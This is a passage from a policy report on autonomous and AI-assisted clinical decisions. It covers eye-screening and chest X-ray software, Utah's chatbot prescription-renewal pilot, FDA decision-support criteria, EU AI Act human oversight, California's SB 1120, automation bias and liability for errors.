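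*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten American primary care sites. Among 819 patients with analysable results, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. A specialist reading the photographs might do better, but many patients never see one. In ACCESS, a randomised trial (Wolf et al., 2024), all the young people with diabetes who were offered an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic completed it. Only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an examination within six months, so without the software many of these patients would have gone unexamined during that time.

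#### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested software of this kind on past X-rays of 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It would have reported 130 of them as normal, sparing radiologists less than 9% of the X-rays. Specialists considered ten of those 130 abnormal, one of them critically so. The software still passed on to radiologists 99% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified only 72% of them. It would spare them a larger share of X-rays from family doctors' patients, which are more often normal.

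#### Prescription renewals in Utah

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a pilot in Utah in which Doctronic's chatbot can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. It can't prescribe controlled drugs or change a treatment.

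The pilot was designed to hand decisions to the system in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests for each group of drugs before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its rules call for a clinician. Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases. Seven months in, the pilot was still in the first stage, with a physician approving every renewal, so the system was not yet deciding alone.

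In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. This figure overstates agreement with the system, because only cases where the first physician had not agreed got a second opinion, which could only raise the figure.

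The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner has developed a stomach ulcer and doesn't mention it, the AI and both physicians can all approve a dangerous renewal, and their agreement would count as a success.

Nonalgorithmic cites later figures from a report by the Utah broadcaster KUER, covering January to September 2026. Of 2,317 requests, the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 cases, reviewers raised a safety concern and both physicians disagreed with the AI. Even as a share of all requests, that is 0.6%, three times the 0.2% in the example above, though a concern is not the same as an injury. Doctronic reports no adverse events. But even if 600 renewals had led to no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.5%. The company also may not hear about a patient who falls ill a month later.

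The state's memorandum acknowledges gaps in the system's information. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it lacks blood test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay, which might show that a doctor had stopped the drug. The Office replies that ordinary renewals are often based on equally little information. Busy doctors approve batches of requests without looking closely, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency supply based on past prescriptions alone. This is a fair point about current practice, but the memorandum also acknowledges that a pharmacist or doctor may be talking to the patient face to face, and that changes over time matter most in long-term illness.

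The Office relies mainly on the choice of drugs to limit the danger, and writes that the list excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use. The memorandum also proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first renewal. For blood thinners, it proposes questions about bleeding before every renewal, current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. These rules are sensible, but they bring back much of the review the pilot was meant to avoid.

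The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Utah has continued to expand its programme, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three new pilots, including one for first prescriptions for acne. First prescriptions go further than renewals because no clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient.

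### Why the antibiotic switch is different

Eye photographs and chest X-rays suit delegation because the software uses the same image a specialist would, and experts can check its answer against that image. The software answers a narrow question and can refer uncertain cases for human review. The result usually goes back to a clinician who knows the patient, so a family doctor can still act on a worrying cough after a normal X-ray. Prescription renewals have fewer of these features. The question is narrow and a doctor once chose the drug, but the right answer depends on what has changed since then, and the software may not have that information.

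This problem is worse for the IV-to-oral switch, as Mr Shah's abscess illustrates. The switch also has no harmless default, because staying on the drip and stopping it too early both carry risks.

Berrevoets and colleagues' Dutch trial provides real error rates for the decision rule. The specialist assessed 194 flagged prescriptions, and software that switched them all would have been wrong about 78. The doctors made no wrong switches but needlessly continued 32 drips. At £15 each, 194 reviews cost £2,910. If each needless continuation costs £100, the doctors' mistakes add £3,200, for a total of £6,110. Review is still the better choice if a wrong switch costs more than about £78 on average (£6,110 ÷ 78), and an infection that returns would cost far more than that.

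The Dutch rules were crude, and better software would make fewer mistakes. If 95% of its flags were correct, and reviewers caught all the wrong ones without adding errors of their own, a £15 review of each flag would be worthwhile only if a wrong switch cost more than £300. It probably still would for a hospital patient with a serious infection, but that is no longer obvious for someone with a simple urinary infection who is eating, drinking and feeling well.

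A hospital could borrow the endoscopy condition from the York and Warwick proposal for such patients. The software would make the switch only if the vital signs were stable and a nurse had recorded that day that the patient could swallow, had no wound or abscess that needed attention, and felt better. The switch would not have to wait for a doctor or pharmacist, but a nurse would still have to go to the bedside and ask.

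## What does the law require of clinicians' review, and who answers for errors?

In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a clinician can check its reasoning. The European Union will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and California allows only licensed clinicians to make some insurance decisions. These rules don't guarantee that the reviewer looks closely at the patient.

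### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's guidance on how it interprets the law, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four criteria, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No images or signals | The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors |
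| Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline |
| Recommendations | It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
| Independent review | The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't rely primarily on it |

The FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing the method and its validation in plain language. The software should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, including missing data. The flag for Mr Hale would fit this advice because it listed the wound findings it hadn't used.

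The criterion requires only that clinicians be able to check the basis for a recommendation. A tool could meet it even if its users rarely opened the explanations, as happened in Bolton and colleagues' antibiotic trial. The criterion also covers only the recommendations that the software makes. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes omission errors, but when the software places a patient near the bottom of a review list, there is no recommendation for a clinician to check.

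#### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the exemption narrowly. The agency's one-page summary of that guidance, *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists risk scores, probabilities of disease and time-critical outputs as signs that software is a device. To be exempt, software generally had to offer a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this seemed to require developers to list several even when only one was clinically appropriate.

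The 2026 revision kept the four criteria, which only Congress can change, but relaxed the FDA's approach to single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should determine that only one option is appropriate.

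The FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation to be a device, but has chosen not to enforce the rules against it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) slightly overstates the exemption by describing such software as potentially outside the device definition. A developer who relies on the FDA's enforcement policy has less protection than one whose software meets all four criteria, because the agency can change the policy without a new law.

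The revision also moved urgency from the recommendations criterion to the independent-review criterion. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because clinicians don't have time to consider other information. The change makes little practical difference, and software for critical, time-sensitive decisions is still a device.

Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004, published by an aeronautics institute. Newer experiments provide better support, showing that wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians. But most of them didn't compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones, so they give little support to the claim that urgency makes automation bias worse.

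### Three tools under the American criteria

British rules apply to Ross and colleagues' system in London, but a company might sell a similar one in the United States. The table shows how the FDA's criteria apply to a ranked list like theirs, to software that measures wounds in photographs, and to a sepsis alert that uses data from the patient's record.

| Criterion | Ranked list from vital signs | Wound-photograph analyser | Sepsis alert |
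|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Doubtful | Fails | Can pass |
| Medical information | Depends on the row above | Fails | Can pass |
| Recommendations | Single score, which the FDA may tolerate | Depends on the output | Fails |
| Independent review | Can pass | Can pass | Fails |
| Likely result | Probably a device | Device | Device |

#### The ranked list

The ranked list is hard to classify because a series of vital signs may count as a "pattern", which the FDA defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally don't count, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from a patient's record do in one of the FDA's examples. The FDA objects to another example, which uses daily readings, but only for other reasons.

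London staff took about six heart rate readings a day, which falls between these examples. Another example suggests that six a day is enough to count as a pattern. The FDA treats repeated blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, as a pattern when software analyses them over 24 hours. A model that forecasts vital signs from 48 hours of readings is probably analysing a pattern too, and almost certainly is in an intensive care unit with hourly readings.

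The other criteria are easier to meet. A switch to tablets can usually wait a few hours, so the pharmacist has time to check the forecasts. In FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that a tool with a single risk score could benefit from the new enforcement policy. They also noted that the law doesn't explicitly exempt software that prioritises patient information, so the guidance's allowance for a prioritised list of treatments doesn't by itself exempt a list of patients.

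A developer could reduce the doubt by building a tool that compares only a patient's latest readings with published switching criteria. In London, a similar rule did almost as well as the forecasts, though it couldn't rank patients. American law therefore gives developers a reason to choose the simpler, slightly less accurate tool.

#### The wound analyser

The wound analyser is the easiest to classify. The FDA counts measuring a structure in an image as analysing the image, so the software is a device even if a nurse checks every outline. The exclusion depends on the type of input, not on how dangerous a mistake would be. Software that uses a nurse's ruler measurements may be exempt, although Linden and colleagues found ruler measurements far less accurate than an imaging device's.

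Once a legally marketed device has measured the wound, the measurement generally counts as medical information, and a separate program can use it without analysing an image. Likewise, software could be exempt if it extracts the mention of Mr Shah's abscess from the radiologist's written report, but not if it finds the abscess in the scan.

#### The sepsis alert

The FDA lists sepsis alerts as an example of a device. The new policy on single recommendations doesn't cover them because they give a specific diagnostic output and support urgent decisions. TechTarget reported that the earlier guidance also listed sepsis prediction tools as devices.

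Hospitals can still use software that counts as a device. What the developer has to prove depends on the software's risk, and many low-risk devices need no FDA review before sale. The exemption from device status best fits unhurried reviews, in which a clinician has time to disagree with the software.

#### Generative AI

The FDA is considering a different approach for devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal to grade each function on two scales. The first runs from giving information that doesn't direct action, to giving information that does, to acting under supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could cause.

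The first scale resembles Liu and Liu's, but under the second, advice can be high-risk even if a person carries it out. Advice on adjusting insulin is one of the FDA's examples. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an output less directive. The agency is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards.

The August 2026 paper doesn't change any policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

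### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a more direct approach. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
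- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The Act mentions automation bias particularly in connection with systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", as clinical decision support does. But knowing about the bias protects clinicians only weakly, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

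*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a developer can display a clear warning, but the hospital decides whether a pharmacist reviews five patients a day or 100. The Act does give hospitals some duties. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure its overseers have competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't list time, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of support.

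#### Which medical software the Act covers, and when

An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess the device. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says this applies to the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including clinical decision support. EU device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. The wound analyser and the sepsis alert would therefore almost certainly be high-risk, and the ranked list probably would be too.

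None of these tools has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main deadlines (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a separate date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

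The duty may also change before it applies. Manufacturers had asked lawmakers to let them meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Lawmakers refused, but gave the European Commission power to limit requirements that duplicate device law. Taylor Wessing reports that in December 2025 the Commission had already proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Until the duty applies, EU device law requires manufacturers to show that their software is safe, but it has no equivalent of Article 14's list.

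### A Californian rule about who decides

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care because it is judged medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

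The rule restricts refusals more than approvals, which makes sense because wrongly refusing a scan may leave a patient without a diagnosis, while wrongly approving one usually costs the insurer some money. In *AI state advocacy policy priorities*, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, lists when a physician must intervene in insurers' decisions as a priority for state laws. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that a speaker criticised insurers for using AI mainly to refuse requests faster and praised one that used it to speed up approvals.

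Hospitals could adopt this asymmetry. For example, software could add a patient to the pharmacist's review list without anyone's approval, but a clinician would have to decide whether to cancel a review that a doctor had requested.

### What stops a review from becoming a signature?

A licensed doctor can sign a decision without reading the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. A law that required only a doctor's signature would allow reviews this short. SB 1120 would not, because it requires reviewers to consider the patient's circumstances, though somebody still has to check that they do.

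Agreement rates alone can't show whether a reviewer is catching the software's errors. In an invented example, software recommends refusing 1,000 requests and the reviewer agrees with 998. The software may be excellent, or the reviewer may be accepting its recommendations without checking them. If independent clinicians re-examined the same cases with the full record and found 50 wrong refusals, including the two the reviewer had rejected, she would have caught only 4% of the errors. A regulator could estimate the share of errors caught by having a random sample of cases re-examined, and could also look at the time spent per case and how often appeals succeed.

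The AI Act sometimes requires more than the ability to review. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 forbids acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for areas such as policing. Lawmakers could require something similar for a few dangerous medical decisions. It would be too expensive for routine ones, and two people who read the same incomplete record could still miss the same fact.

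Ben Green, who studies technology policy, doubts that individual reviewers can provide the protection such laws promise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises his alternative, in which an institution must justify and evaluate its use of an algorithm and submit it to democratic review. A hospital board is unlikely to hold a public vote on an antibiotic list, but it could be required to show, before launch and every year afterwards, that reviewers catch enough errors to justify relying on them. That would be a better test of oversight than checking whether clinicians have an override button.

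A useful review also includes something the clinician must find out. The pharmacist who has to ask about Mr Hale's wound can't complete the review just by reading the software's explanation. Hospitals can require such questions without a new law.

### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

When a patient sues a clinician for negligence, the court generally asks whether the care met the standard of a reasonably competent professional. The same standard applies when the clinician has advice from software. If the pharmacist recommends tablets for Mr Hale without anyone checking his wound, she can't defend herself just by pointing to a score of 82%, especially if the flag included a warning that the score didn't account for the wound.

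Overriding correct advice can look worse in hindsight, because the software's log shows that the clinician received a warning and dismissed it. The log may not show how many false warnings she had received that week. Most alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, for example, were false. Anyone judging her decision fairly would consider how likely the alert was to be correct when she saw it, as well as how it turned out.

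If people blame clinicians more for overriding right advice than for following wrong advice, the law can discourage them from using what they know. Suppose a clinician who wrongly overrides faces a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit, and one who wrongly follows faces a 30% chance. (These figures are invented too.) If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, her risk is

0.6 × (1 − p) if she overrides, and 0.3 × p if she follows

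These are equal when p is two thirds. A clinician who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would follow advice she thought was 60% likely to be wrong.

Experiments suggest that such an asymmetry is plausible in some cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI gave treatment advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they judged the doctor no more favourably for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

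In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. But clinicians may respond to what they expect jurors to think, and the physicians Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed already worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing.

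### The reviewer who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, because blaming the human operator protects the system's reputation. A doctor who must approve hundreds of drafted orders a day could easily end up in this position.

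The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, has put most of the responsibility on physicians. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association objected to the federation's principles, which he said would make physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools. Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals that buy or introduce AI poorly should bear some liability, and he also raised the role of developers.

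Ehrenfeld argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. He told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the vendor, or the organisation that bought the software. The AMA developed this position in a brief released in November 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against clinical AI harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control.

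The principle in the AMA's brief is sound, although the brief isn't law and the AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in limiting their liability. In the case of the infant who died at one of Penda's clinics, the red alert may never have appeared on the screen. The clinician could still have noticed the infant's low oxygen herself, but only the people who built and installed the software could have fixed the display. Making her solely liable would give them little reason to fix it.

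Dividing responsibility doesn't excuse a careless clinician. A speaker on the panel Medical Economics covered said physicians remain ultimately responsible for patients' outcomes, and asked for mandatory disclosure of what AI tools can and can't do. Those positions are compatible if "responsible" means answerable for the part of the decision the physician can control. Greater liability may do little to improve reviews, since telling physicians at the start that they were fully responsible made no difference in Liu and Wu's experiment.

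Patients may find it hard to hold a developer liable if a clinician made the final decision. In many American states, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, and a software company may argue that the same rule protects it. This gives companies a financial reason to leave the final decision to a clinician, even one who has no time to disagree with the software.

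European law is moving the other way. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A hospital or clinician can still be liable for their own negligence, so a defect in the software would not excuse a pharmacist who approved a switch without checking the wound.
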